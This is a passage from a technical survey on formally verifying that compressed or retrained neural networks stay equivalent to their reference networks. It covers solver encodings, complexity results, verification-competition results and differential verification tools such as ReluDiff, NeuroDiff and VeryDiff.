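- **Shared input:** −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- **Reference network:** a = 1.04x, h = ReLU(a), y = 1.96h
- **Altered network:** a′ = 1.0x, h′ = ReLU(a′), y′ = 2.0h′
- **Violation:** y − y′ ≥ 0.04 or y′ − y ≥ 0.04

Both networks must receive the same input x. If each had its own input, the solver could give 1 to the reference and −1 to the altered network and return a meaningless gap of about 2.

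This query is small enough to solve by hand. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, which gives four cases. If both pass their inputs through, the gap is 0.0384x, which is at most 0.0384 in this region. If both output zero, there is no gap. The two mixed cases are impossible because x would have to be both negative and non-negative. No case allows a violation, so the pair is ε-equivalent on this region.

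Only the last constraint depends on the equivalence property. For ε-equivalence with several outputs, the query repeats this constraint for each output and joins the copies with "or". For Top-1 equivalence, it lists every way the two networks could choose different classes, or 90 combinations for ten classes. δ-Top-1 equivalence is harder to express because softmax contains exponentials and most solvers of this kind accept only linear arithmetic.

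### Two encodings of a ReLU

Everything in the query is linear except the ReLUs. A mixed-integer programming solver handles linear inequalities in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. To express h = ReLU(a) in this form, the verifier first computes bounds L and U such that a lies between them everywhere in the region. If L is negative and U is positive, it adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1, along with four inequalities:

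h ≥ 0

h ≥ a

h ≤ U·d

h ≤ a − L·(1 − d)

When d = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ a. Together with h ≥ a, this forces h to equal a, and since h can't be negative, neither can a. When d = 0, the third inequality forces h to be zero, and the second then requires a ≤ 0. The two values of d correspond to the two straight pieces of the ReLU. If L and U have the same sign, the neuron is stable, meaning it stays on one piece throughout the region, so it needs no d.

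The solver first lets every d take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program it can solve quickly. This relaxed problem also allows values that the networks cannot produce. In the example, L is −1.04 and U is 1.04 for the reference neuron. At x = 0 with d = 0.5, the inequalities allow h to be as large as 0.52, although its true value is 0. The relaxed gap between the two outputs can then reach 1.0192, while the true maximum is 0.0384. The solver therefore has to fix some of the d variables at 0 or 1 and solve the relaxed problem again on each branch. If the relaxed problem has no solution on a branch, the solver can discard that branch. Tighter bounds L and U make this happen sooner, so verifiers often spend a lot of time computing them.

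*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* expresses the same ReLU as a logical formula, in which ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

(a ≥ 0 ∧ h = a) ∨ (a < 0 ∧ h = 0)

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a search over true-or-false choices (here, which side of each ∨ holds) with a procedure that checks whether the chosen equations and inequalities can all be true. When they conflict, the solver records the reason and avoids repeating the same combination. The formula doesn't need the bounds L and U, but without them the solver has no quick way to determine which neurons are stable.

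### How hard the search can get

Two ACAS Xu networks together have 600 ReLUs, which gives about 4 × 10^180 combinations of linear pieces. Solvers rule out most of these without checking each one, but complexity theory limits how much any such shortcut can help.

Teuber and colleagues proved that finding an ε-violation is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", and an NP-complete problem is one in NP that is at least as hard as every other problem there. Finding a violation is in NP because anyone can check a proposed input by running both networks on it. To show that it is also NP-complete, they started from a proof by Katz and colleagues that deciding whether a single ReLU network can meet given linear constraints on its input and output is NP-complete. For any such network N, one can build a second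 network that adds a quantity to N's outputs. This quantity reaches ε exactly when all the constraints hold, so finding an ε-violation between the two networks solves the original problem.

Turning a logic puzzle into a network also shows the difficulty. The puzzle is a formula made of c clauses, such as "p or not q or r", and deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause is a standard NP-complete problem. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and one neuron for each clause. For the clause above, the neuron is ReLU(q − p − r), which equals 1 when p = 0, q = 1 and r = 0, and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. When every input is 0 or 1, the neurons sum to the number of violated clauses.

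Inputs between 0 and 1 could lower the clause count by half-satisfying several clauses, so the network also adds a penalty of c·min(t, 1 − t) for each input t, which takes two more ReLUs. Moving an input away from 0 or 1 then adds at least as much penalty as it removes from the clause count. The total s is 0 at an assignment that satisfies the formula, and at least 1 everywhere if no such assignment exists.

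A network that always outputs 0 and one that outputs ReLU(1 − s) differ by 1 at some input if the formula has a solution, and agree everywhere if it doesn't. For Top-1 equivalence, suppose the first network always chooses class A, while the second gives A the score s and class B the score ½. The second network chooses B somewhere only if the formula has a solution. A fast method for finding either kind of violation would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

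Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, a sound and complete verifier must take impractically long on some pairs of networks. This is a worst-case result, so a particular trained network may still be easy to verify on a particular region. If only 20 neurons are unstable there, at most about a million combinations remain. The competition includes 100 puzzles of this kind, each with up to 100 variables, to test whether verifiers give correct answers. Four tools solved all of them in 2026.

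The result also implies that the evidence for a violation is always short, whereas a proof that none exists may have to be enormous. Similarly, in experiments, solvers often find counterexamples in seconds on networks for which they can't complete a proof.

### The first equivalence solvers

The earliest exact encoding was for binarised networks, an extreme form of quantisation in which the weights and the values passed between layers are almost all +1 or −1. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues translated such a network entirely into true-or-false logic in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, released in 2017 and published in 2018. In one example, a neuron outputs +1 whenever x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1. The inputs can only be +1 or −1, so this means "x₁ is +1 or x₂ is −1". For neurons with more inputs, the condition becomes "at least D of these statements are true", which the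 encoding expresses with extra variables that keep a running count.

Narodytska and colleagues check equivalence by joining the formulas for two networks, giving both the same input and requiring their output classes to differ. The 2017 version of their paper gives no times for this query because its experiments test only whether a single network keeps its answer when the pixels change slightly. For a digit classifier with 500 neurons in its four internal blocks, the formulas had about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average. When each pixel could change by at most one brightness level, the solver settled 180 of 200 images, taking 77 seconds on average. An equivalence query would contain two networks and usually cover a larger region of inputs.

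Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz (2020) used mixed-integer programming for ordinary ReLU networks in their tool MilpEquiv. According to Teuber and colleagues, it worked well on small pairs, such as two digit classifiers with 64-pixel images and 84 ReLUs in total. It can also compute how far the input may move from a given image before the two networks violate the property. The two networks don't need matching layers, so the method works after distillation.

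Teuber and colleagues used geometric path enumeration instead of integer variables. The verifier passes the whole input region through the network as a geometric shape. Each linear layer stretches, rotates and shifts the shape. If a ReLU's input is positive on one part of the shape and negative on another, the verifier cuts the shape in two. On each final piece, the network's output is a linear function of the input.

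For equivalence, the verifier then sends each piece of the input region through the second network, which may cut it further. Both networks are linear on each resulting piece, so their difference is too, and a linear program finds the largest difference on that piece. In the small example, the first network cuts the region at x = 0 and the second makes no further cuts.

With real networks, the number of pieces can grow exponentially. The exact method took 54,390 seconds in total on nine test pairs. A faster version encloses a shape in a slightly larger one instead of cutting it, and returns to make the cut only if the proof fails. This reduced the total to 1,553 seconds. Teuber and colleagues compared that version with MilpEquiv, allowing three hours for each pair:

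| Networks compared | Property | Path enumeration | MilpEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 1_1 and retrained copy | ε = 0.05 | 167 s | over 3 h |
| ACAS Xu 1_1 and smaller student | ε = 0.05 | 85 s | over 3 h |
| ACAS Xu 1_2 and retrained copy | ε = 0.05 | 327 s | over 3 h |
| ACAS Xu 1_2 and smaller student | ε = 0.05 | 109 s | 320 s |
| Digits, large | ε = 15 | 36 s | 20 s |
| Digits, small | Top-1 | 14 s | 4 s |
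| Digits, medium | Top-1 | 95 s | 4 s |
| Digits, large | Top-1 | 13 s | 26 s |
| Digits, larger | Top-1 | 707 s | 386 s |

Path enumeration did best on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and mostly lost on the digit classifiers, which have 64. The choice of input region also affects the times. For each pair of networks, the researchers picked a region that was hard for the exact version of their own method, and they trained the networks so that equivalence was likely to hold in some parts of the input space. The table is therefore weak evidence of how often a typical compressed network would pass.

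Path enumeration had a clearer advantage in finding counterexamples. The researchers built 900 regions around inputs on which the networks were known to disagree, and gave each tool two minutes per region. Path enumeration found a counterexample in 890 of them and MilpEquiv in 305.

The SMT approach ran into difficulty much sooner. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* reports tests with Z3, a general-purpose solver, on a laptop. To check that the encoding worked, the researchers first compared identical networks, and Z3 confirmed their equivalence in about 25 minutes even with 5.6 million parameters in each. They then changed a few randomly chosen parameters in a digit classifier that had 7,960. With one change, Z3 took 30 seconds to prove that no output moved by 10 or more, but it couldn't settle Top-1 equivalence within ten minutes. With two changes, it timed out on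 every property. Quantisation, by comparison, usually changes nearly all of a network's parameters.

Z3 completed some proofs for networks that recognise three consecutive ones in a string of ten bits. It took 182 seconds to prove Top-1 equivalence between a network with one hidden layer of 35 neurons and another with two layers of 15. Ten bits have only 1,024 combinations, so if those are the only inputs that matter, running both networks on all of them is faster and just as conclusive. On digit classifiers with 200 neurons in each hidden layer, Z3 found counterexamples in about two minutes.

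### Product networks

Most work on neural-network verification concerns a single network. Researchers can still use those tools for equivalence by merging the pair into a product network, which has one input and computes both sets of outputs. For the small example, the product network has two hidden neurons and a final layer that subtracts:

D = 1.96 · ReLU(1.04x) − 2.0 · ReLU(1.0x)

An ordinary verifier can then check whether D stays between −0.04 and 0.04. Larger networks merge the same way. The two weight matrices in each layer become blocks of one bigger matrix, with zeros wherever a neuron in one network would connect to a neuron in the other. If one network has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values along unchanged. A product of two ACAS Xu networks has six hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and half the entries in the matrices between those layers are zeros. Teuber and colleagues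 avoided this construction because the larger matrices and extra layers would slow their method down.

α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, has the best recent results among general verifiers. It replaces each unstable ReLU with two straight lines, one above the function and one below it. It then combines these lines across layers to get linear functions of the input that bound the final output above and below. The α refers to adjustable slopes, which it tunes to tighten the bounds. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases, such as a ≥ 0 and a < 0 for the input a to one ReLU, and repeats the calculation. The β variables incorporate each case's conditions into the bounds. The calculation consists mainly of matrix operations, which run well on graphics processors. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also use mixed-integer programming.

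Marabou is closer to an SMT solver. It developed from Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It handles the linear constraints with the simplex algorithm and splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary.

Product networks make these tools available immediately, but they don't show a general verifier which neurons are near copies of each other. The verifier approximates each neuron separately, so errors that would cancel in the difference can add up instead. In the small example, straight-line bounds allow D to reach 1.0192 until the verifier splits the region at x = 0. Two 300-neuron networks may need very many such splits. VeryDiff later tested general verifiers for this weakness.

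### A query language for several networks

VNN-LIB is the standard language for writing verification queries. Its first version assumed a single network with one input and one output, so anyone who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them by hand first. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that merging prevents solvers from sharing bounds between the copies. Merging also means that the solver verifies a different file from the ones that will run.

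Their new version lets one query name several networks. After a line with the version number, the example query could read:

```
(declare-network reference
  (declare-input x float32 [1])
  (declare-output y float32 [1]))
(declare-network altered (isomorphic-to reference)
  (declare-input u float32 [1])
  (declare-output v float32 [1]))
(assert (== x[0] u[0]))
(assert (and (>= x[0] -1.0) (<= x[0] 1.0)))
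(assert (or (>= (- y[0] v[0]) 0.04)
            (>= (- v[0] y[0]) 0.04)))
```

The first assertion makes the inputs equal, the second sets the region and the third describes a violation. The label `isomorphic-to` means that the networks have the same structure, though their weights may differ, while `equal-to` introduces another copy of the same network. A solver can use either label to match neurons across the pair. A solver that does not use the labels gains no advantage over working with a product network.

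### What verifiers could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on shared problems every year since 2020. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The regular track contained 3,373 problems, nearly all about a single network, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. All the benchmarks in the regular track had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, and four in the extended track came only in that format.

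ACAS Xu shows how much the tools have improved. The competition uses 186 safety properties of the 45 public networks. In the original experiments, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per property.

The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The time limit averaged 20 minutes per property. Each property concerns small changes to one photograph, affecting anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. These results show that a network's size alone doesn't prevent a proof when the region of inputs is small enough. The proofs don't cover photographs in general, and they don't compare VGGNet16 with a compressed version.

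Even the best tools can fail on much smaller networks. One benchmark contains 60 problems on image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. Its proposer deliberately included problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, more than any other tool.

A verifier's answer is also only as reliable as its code. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, yet eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty. NeuralSAT received 94 and α,β-CROWN received one. Some penalties were for missing or invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. The organisers check each counterexample by running the network, under strict rules on rounding, but they have no comparable check for a claim that a property holds. On a benchmark of 200 problems about image transformers, a tool called ACT reported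 proving every property, while no other tool reported proving more than 123. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. The benchmark's creators had removed most of the problems with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

`isomorphic_acasxu_2026` appears to be the benchmark closest to equivalence checking. It has 50 networks and 50 problems, at about 100 seconds per problem. The competition report doesn't yet describe its properties, but they probably relate the outputs of ACAS Xu networks that share a structure, because the benchmark's name matches the new VNN-LIB label and it exists only in the 2.0 format. It's unclear whether it tests ε-equivalence, Top-1 equivalence or something else. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of the properties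 and found counterexamples to the other four. PyRAT proved 40 and found no counterexamples, Vibecheck proved 34 and found four, and CORA proved 28 and found four. No other tool scored. If these problems compare pairs, proofs about two networks at once are now practical at the size of ACAS Xu, which is about ten thousand times smaller than VGGNet16.

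## Proof by bounding the difference layer by layer

When a network's weights are rounded, each neuron remains a near copy of the neuron in the same position in the reference network. Differential verification uses this similarity by passing the input region through both networks together and, at every layer, bounding the gap between each neuron and its counterpart. The last layer's bounds limit the gap between the outputs, as ε-equivalence requires. The two networks need matching layers, so the method suits quantisation, pruning and retraining but not distillation.

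### What separate bounds lose

In the small example pair, with x between 0 and 1, the reference output, 1.96 · ReLU(1.04x), ranges from 0 to 2.0384, and the altered output, 2.0 · ReLU(1.0x), ranges from 0 to 2. A verifier that uses only these two ranges can bound the difference no more tightly than from 0 − 2 to 2.0384 − 0, or [−2, 2.0384], although the true difference never exceeds 0.0384.

Both ranges are exact, so all of the error comes from subtracting them. A difference of −2 would require x to be 0 in the reference network and 1 in the altered one.

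Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) introduced differential verification for neural networks in *ReluDiff*, along with a tool of the same name. They first tested whether the tool could prove that a network behaves like an exact copy of itself, which any equivalence checker should be able to do. ReluDiff proved it in less than a second, while ReluVal, a verifier for single networks, timed out after several hours on the two networks merged into one. DeepPoly, another single-network verifier, could not have proved it in any amount of time.

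### The rule for a linear layer

Suppose a neuron receives one value from the layer before, h₁ in the reference network and h₂ in the altered one. The weights are w₁ and w₂, and the biases are b₁ and b₂. The gap between the two results is

(w₁h₁ + b₁) − (w₂h₂ + b₂)

Adding and subtracting w₁h₂ turns this into

w₁(h₁ − h₂) + (w₁ − w₂)h₂ + (b₁ − b₂)

The first term is the old gap multiplied by the reference weight. The second is the gap created by the change in the weight, which depends on the size of the value passing through that connection. The third is the change in the bias. A neuron with many incoming connections sums the first two terms over all of them.

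If the networks are identical, the second and third terms are zero. Both networks receive the same input, so the old gap also starts at zero and stays zero through every layer.

In the example pair, the hidden neurons receive 1.04x and 1.0x, so the gap between them is 0.04x. For x between 0 and 1, that is an interval from 0 to 0.04. Neither value is negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. The output layer then gives

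1.96 · [0, 0.04] + (1.96 − 2.0) · [0, 1] = [−0.04, 0.0784]

This interval is about 34 times narrower than the one from separate ranges. It is still too wide, because its lower end combines x = 0 in the first term with x = 1 in the second. The verifier can avoid this by keeping the gap as a formula in x for as long as possible:

1.96 · 0.04x − 0.04 · x = 0.0384x

This is exactly the true difference. The two rounding errors partly cancel, and the formula preserves the cancellation.

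### What a ReLU does to a gap

The formula remains exact only while every ReLU stays on one of its straight pieces. Within the input region, a neuron can be always on, always off or unstable, so a pair of neurons has nine possible combinations. The four combinations without an unstable neuron are easy. The gap passes through unchanged if both neurons are on and becomes zero if both are off. If only one is on, the gap equals that neuron's value, with a minus sign if the neuron belongs to the altered network.

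In two more combinations, one neuron is off and the other is unstable, so the gap is the unstable neuron's output, which the verifier has already bounded. The remaining three combinations, in which one neuron is unstable and the other is on or also unstable, need a new approximation.

That approximation relies on the fact that ReLU never widens a gap or reverses its direction. If the inputs to two ReLUs differ by d, their outputs differ by some amount between 0 and d. The output gap is d when both inputs are positive, 0 when both are negative, and the part of the gap above zero when one is positive and the other negative. A small gap therefore stays small even if the verifier can't determine whether either neuron is on.

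With x between −1 and 1, both hidden neurons in the example are unstable. The gap before the ReLU is 0.04x, which lies between −0.04 and 0.04, and the gap after it must lie in the same interval. The gap after the ReLU also always lies between two sloping lines, 0.02x − 0.02 and 0.02x + 0.02. These bounds are better because they keep some of the dependence on x, so more of the error can cancel in the next layer.

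| Method, for x between −1 and 1 | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Separate range for each network | −2 to 2.0384 |
| Gap as an interval | −0.1184 to 0.0784 |
| Gap between sloping lines | −0.0784 to 0.0584 |
| True range | 0 to 0.0384 |

The sloping lines prove ε-equivalence for ε = 0.1, but the interval narrowly fails to. Neither proves it for ε = 0.04, although the networks are ε-equivalent at that value too.

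### Splitting the input region

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can cut the input region in two and try again on each part. In the example, one cut at x = 0 is enough to prove the claim for ε = 0.04, because both neurons are then stable on each part.

With more than one input, the verifier has to choose which input's range to cut. Paulsen and colleagues give the example ReLU(5x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂), where x₁ lies between 1 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Simple interval arithmetic puts the result between 4 and 17. Cutting the range of x₁ in half leaves these bounds unchanged, because the bounds on the x₁ term were already exact. Cutting the range of x₂ at zero gives 5 to 16, which is the true range.

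An input can strongly affect both networks but hardly affect the difference between their outputs. ReluDiff therefore estimates how fast that difference changes with each input, multiplies the rate by the width of the input's range, and splits the range of the input with the largest product. Before splitting, it tries a few sample inputs in case one is a counterexample.

Splitting input ranges works well for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. It is much less effective for images, because halving the range of every pixel would create far too many pieces to check. Paulsen and colleagues designed ReluDiff mainly for control systems with few inputs, and they leave open whether splitting inputs is a good strategy elsewhere.

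### From intervals to sloping bounds

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 842 problems involving ACAS Xu networks, digit classifiers and a network that uses a phone's motion sensors to recognise activities such as walking. Each altered network was the original with its weights cut from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point. ReluDiff proved ε-equivalence in 745 cases, while ReluVal, the better of the two general tools, proved it in 413. For one flight scenario covering 42 ACAS Xu networks, ReluDiff finished in under 50 seconds after examining about 66,000 pieces of the input region. ReluVal took over six hours and examined more than 66 million pieces.

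The compression in those results was very mild. The tolerance for ACAS Xu was also loose, at ε = 0.05 for scores that range from −0.5 to 0.5, so a compressed network could satisfy it and still give different advice than the original.

ReluDiff usually reduced a gap to a plain interval once it met an unstable neuron. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) replaced these intervals with sloping bounds like those in the table above. It also used variables to represent some of the gaps that the verifier can't determine exactly. Suppose the variable g represents the gap at an unstable pair. If one path to the output contributes 2g and another contributes −1.5g, the total is 0.5g. Without the variable, the verifier would have to treat the two contributions as unrelated and allow for an error of up to 3.5 times the size of g.

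Their worked example is a network with two inputs between −2 and 2, two hidden layers of two neurons, and weights rounded to whole numbers. Each method gave these bounds on the output difference:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds, then subtraction | −21.83 | 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 | 2.56 |
| Sloping bounds | −1.97 | 1.42 |
| Sloping bounds and named gaps | −1.65 | 1.18 |

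Each named gap enlarges the matrices that the verifier has to multiply. NeuroDiff also doesn't allow one named gap to refer to another, so a new name in a later layer displaces the earlier ones. NeuroDiff therefore names only a limited number of gaps, starting with the earliest layers, where errors have the most layers left to grow through.

The two techniques work much better together than separately. On a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, Paulsen and Wang let every pixel vary by 8 grey levels out of 255 and measured the smallest ε that each method could prove without splitting. This ε averaged 3.80 for an improved version of ReluDiff. Named gaps alone lowered it only to 3.77 and sloping bounds alone to 2.39, but the combination lowered it to 1.30. On ACAS Xu, they reduced the tolerance to ε = 0.01. In the hardest scenario, NeuroDiff proved equivalence for 41 of 45 networks,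 while the improved ReluDiff did so for 15.

### Zonotopes for the gap

Removing whole neurons from a layer makes it thinner, so it no longer matches the corresponding layer in the original network. Teuber and colleagues cite VeriPrune, a 2024 tool for pruned networks, for solving this by filling the thinner layer with rows of zeros. They did the same in VeryDiff, and one of their benchmarks was a set of pruned digit classifiers named after VeriPrune.

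VeryDiff describes the possible values at each layer with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reachable from a centre by moving along a fixed list of directions, called generators, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. A rectangle is a zonotope with two generators at right angles, and adding a third generator in the plane generally gives a hexagon. A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly to another. An unstable ReLU requires an approximation, so the verifier adds a generator to cover the possible error. A neuron's largest value within the zonotope is its value at the centre plus the absolute values of its entries in all the generators.

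For the example pair with x between −1 and 1, let e₁ be the factor for the input, so that x = e₁. After the ReLU, the zonotopes are:

- **Reference neuron:** 0.26 + 0.52e₁ + 0.26e₂
- **Altered neuron:** 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃
- **Gap:** 0.02e₁ + 0.02e₄

Here e₂, e₃ and e₄ are the approximation errors. Multiplying the first two lines by the output weights and subtracting gives a difference that lies between −1.0192 and 1.0384. The shared factor e₁ nearly cancels, but e₂ and e₃ are separate factors, so they add up, even though the two errors are almost the same in reality.

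Applying the linear-layer rule to the third line gives −0.01 + 0.0192e₁ − 0.01e₃ + 0.0392e₄, which lies between −0.0784 and 0.0584. In a network this small, this range is no better than the one from the sloping lines. In deeper networks, each factor remains the same variable through all the later layers, so its contributions can cancel, as those of NeuroDiff's named gaps do.

VeryDiff computes all three zonotopes together. For ε-equivalence, it checks whether the gap's bounds stay within ε, and if they don't, it halves the input region along the input that seems to have the most influence. It can also compare a network with a version that replaces ReLU with polynomials to run on encrypted data. QEBVerif, a tool for networks that run in integer arithmetic, also tracks the gap layer by layer.

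### Differential verification against general tools

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN and Marabou, which treat the pair as a single product network, and with two older equivalence checkers. The altered networks were pruned, and some were also trained further. The first four results columns cover ε-equivalence, and the last covers δ-Top-1 equivalence for CERN's jet classifiers.

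| Tool | ACAS Xu: proofs | ACAS Xu: counter­examples | Digits: proofs | Digits: counter­examples | CERN: proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 | 77 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 | 18 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 | – |
| Path enumeration | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 | – |
| MilpEquiv | 16 | 3 | – | – | – |

VeryDiff produced the most proofs in every group. On problems that both tools solved, it was typically 15 times faster than α,β-CROWN for ACAS Xu and over 300 times faster for the CERN networks. On the digit classifiers, α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time refining the bounds on individual neurons. Teuber and colleagues therefore warn that the speed comparison on these classifiers may exaggerate VeryDiff's advantage, though they consider the number of extra proofs accurate. In a separate comparison with NeuroDiff, VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu problems, compared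 with 121 for NeuroDiff, and 457 digit problems, compared with 410 for NeuroDiff.

The programs in these comparisons differ in more than whether they track the gap. Another test better isolated that effect by comparing VeryDiff with a version of itself that subtracts the two ordinary zonotopes at the end. On the digit classifiers from the VeriPrune benchmark, the full version proved about 15 times as many cases.

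VeryDiff does worse at finding counterexamples for digit classifiers, where even the older path enumeration tool found more. It tries only the centre of each region and the points where its bounds look worst, while α,β-CROWN runs an attack guided by the networks' gradients. An engineer who expects the networks to differ should probably run such an attack first, since it could be combined with differential verification without changing the proof method.

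Habeeb and Prabhakar argued in 2024 for using general tools instead. They build a product network and run existing tools on it to find which output differences are reachable. This works even after distillation, and it benefits from every improvement in general verifiers, which have many more developers than equivalence checkers do.

Teuber and colleagues reply that their results settle the question in favour of specialised tools, but only for networks with similar weights. They acknowledge that the advantage may shrink as ReLU approximations accumulate and as the weights differ more, which makes the second term of the linear-layer rule larger. General verifiers have also improved since that comparison. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems in the benchmark that appears to compare ACAS Xu networks.

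The two approaches may soon merge. Teuber and colleagues suggest building differential reasoning into general verifiers, which could use the labels in VNN-LIB 2.0 to pair the neurons.

### Why Top-1 equivalence gains nothing

Tracking the gap more than doubled the number of ε-equivalence proofs on digit classifiers compared with α,β-CROWN. In experiments on Top-1 equivalence, however, it only slowed VeryDiff down.

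The reason is easiest to see with two classes. Let m be the reference network's lead, the score of its chosen class minus the score of the other. If the verifier proves that compression reduces this lead by at most d, the altered network's lead is at least m − d. Top-1 equivalence covers every input in the region, including those where m is barely above zero, so the guaranteed lead is only about −d. A better verifier might reduce d from 1 to 0.01, but a guaranteed lead of −0.01 still allows the class to change. Any proof of Top-1 equivalence therefore has to come from bounds on the altered network itself. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits every kind of differential verification, whichever shapes it uses to describe the difference between the networks.

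δ-Top-1 equivalence removes the inputs that cause the trouble, because a confidence of at least δ implies a minimum lead. The threshold δ can be any value from 0.5 up to but not including 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(z_k) gives class k a confidence of

1 / (1 + Σ e^(z_j − z_k))

where the sum runs over the other classes. If this is at least δ, the sum is at most (1 − δ)/δ. Every term in the sum is positive, so each one is also at most (1 − δ)/δ. Taking logarithms gives

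z_k − z_j ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)) for every other class j.

At δ = 0.9, the lead is at least ln 9, or about 2.2, so the altered network must choose the same class if compression reduces the lead by less than that. This holds, for example, if every score changes by less than 1.09. A tighter bound on the gap is now useful because it can bring d below the minimum lead. That minimum is about 4.6 at δ = 0.99 and zero at δ = 0.5, where the verifier faces the original problem again.

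This condition is linear, so VeryDiff can put it into a linear program and avoid the exponentials in softmax. For each ordered pair of classes k and j, the program computes the most by which the altered network could score j above k when k has the required lead in the reference network. The gap zonotope links the scores of the two networks. If this amount is not positive for any pair, the networks are δ-Top-1 equivalent on that region. Five classes require up to 20 calculations.

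With more than two classes, the linear condition is too loose and includes some inputs whose confidence is below δ. With five classes, for example, the top class's score can exceed every other score by 2.2 while the confidence is only 69%. VeryDiff then has to prove agreement on some inputs that the property doesn't cover, so it may fail to prove a true claim, although this can't make it prove a false one. The discrepancy disappears as δ approaches 1.

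On the CERN networks at δ = 0.99, tracking the gap made VeryDiff up to 677 times faster than the version that subtracts ordinary zonotopes. The speedup shrinks at extreme thresholds such as 1 − 10^−7, where the reference network's lead is at least 16 and even a loose bound on the gap may be enough.

### How much of the input space a certificate covers

Most ε-equivalence certificates for image classifiers cover tiny regions. The largest regions NeuroDiff certified for a digit classifier let every pixel vary by 6 grey levels in either direction. Such a region occupies about one part in 10^1041 of the space of possible images. That fraction exaggerates the problem, because nearly all possible images are noise that no camera would produce. But two people's handwritten sevens differ by far more than 6 grey levels in many pixels, so a certificate around one almost never covers the other.

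Widening the region makes ε-equivalence harder to satisfy and to prove. In the example pair, the difference is 0.0384x, so doubling the range of x doubles the smallest ε for which ε-equivalence holds. Top-1 equivalence usually fails on a wide region too, because compression moves the boundaries between classes.

δ-Top-1 equivalence can cover a wide region because it leaves out a strip around each boundary. This is how Teuber and colleagues obtained proofs for the CERN networks on wide boxes of measurements. The width of the strip depends on δ, so a certificate is informative only if δ is low enough to include a useful share of real inputs. α,β-CROWN proved a guarantee for just ten of the CERN networks. VeryDiff matched or improved on the threshold each time, but on three of the ten, neither tool could do better than δ = 1 − 10^−7. Teuber and colleagues describe this as an extremely limited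 guarantee. An engineer can check how much a threshold leaves out by counting how often the reference network reaches it on recorded data.

The excluded inputs are also the ones most likely to change class. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed language models mostly changed answers where the original model's top choice was only slightly ahead of the next, and the same should hold for other classifiers. A δ-Top-1 certificate does not cover those changes, but it rules out a rarer and more worrying failure, in which the reference network is confident and the altered network picks a different class.

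A deployed device normally has only the altered network, so it can't measure the reference network's confidence to tell whether a δ-Top-1 certificate covers a particular input. ε-equivalence is symmetric between the two networks, so the device can use the altered network's outputs instead. If the altered network's top class leads by at least 2ε on an input in the certified region, the reference network must choose the same class. The device can check this lead at runtime and pass the remaining cases to a person or a backup system.

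### Two runs of one network

Two tools from 2026 apply differential verification to a related problem, global robustness, which is whether small changes to an input can have a large effect on the output anywhere in a wide region of inputs. They compare two runs of one network on slightly different inputs. The weights are now equal, so the second and third terms of the linear-layer rule vanish, but the gap no longer starts at zero. Both tools were tested only on this problem, not on comparing a network with a compressed version.

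Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, built a tool called TwoSafe on top of VeryDiff. The main difficulty was to describe two inputs that are close but not equal. If both runs share all their factors, the zonotopes allow only identical inputs. If they share none, the verifier loses the information that the inputs are close. TwoSafe gives both inputs a large shared factor and a small factor each. For inputs between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1, these are:

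- **First input:** 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂
- **Second input:** 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃

TwoSafe also has to split the region by these factors instead of cutting the input range at a point, because that could separate two nearby inputs and miss the pair.

The property TwoSafe proves resembles δ-Top-1 equivalence. If the network classifies an input with confidence above a threshold, every input within a given distance must receive the same class. The previous method handled networks with at most 15 ReLUs. For the activity recogniser, which has 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs, TwoSafe took 1.4 seconds to prove the property over the entire normalised input range, with a threshold of 0.6 and a distance of 0.001. This network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier. A CERN jet classifier was harder, although it has only 80 ReLUs. TwoSafe proved the property in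 under a second at a threshold of 0.9, but at 0.8 it ran out of time after two hours.

A guarantee of this kind holds trivially if the network never reaches the required confidence in the region. Athavale and colleagues searched for inputs on which each network reaches that confidence, and found them for every network except the one from ACAS Xu. The same check would be sensible for a δ-Top-1 certificate.

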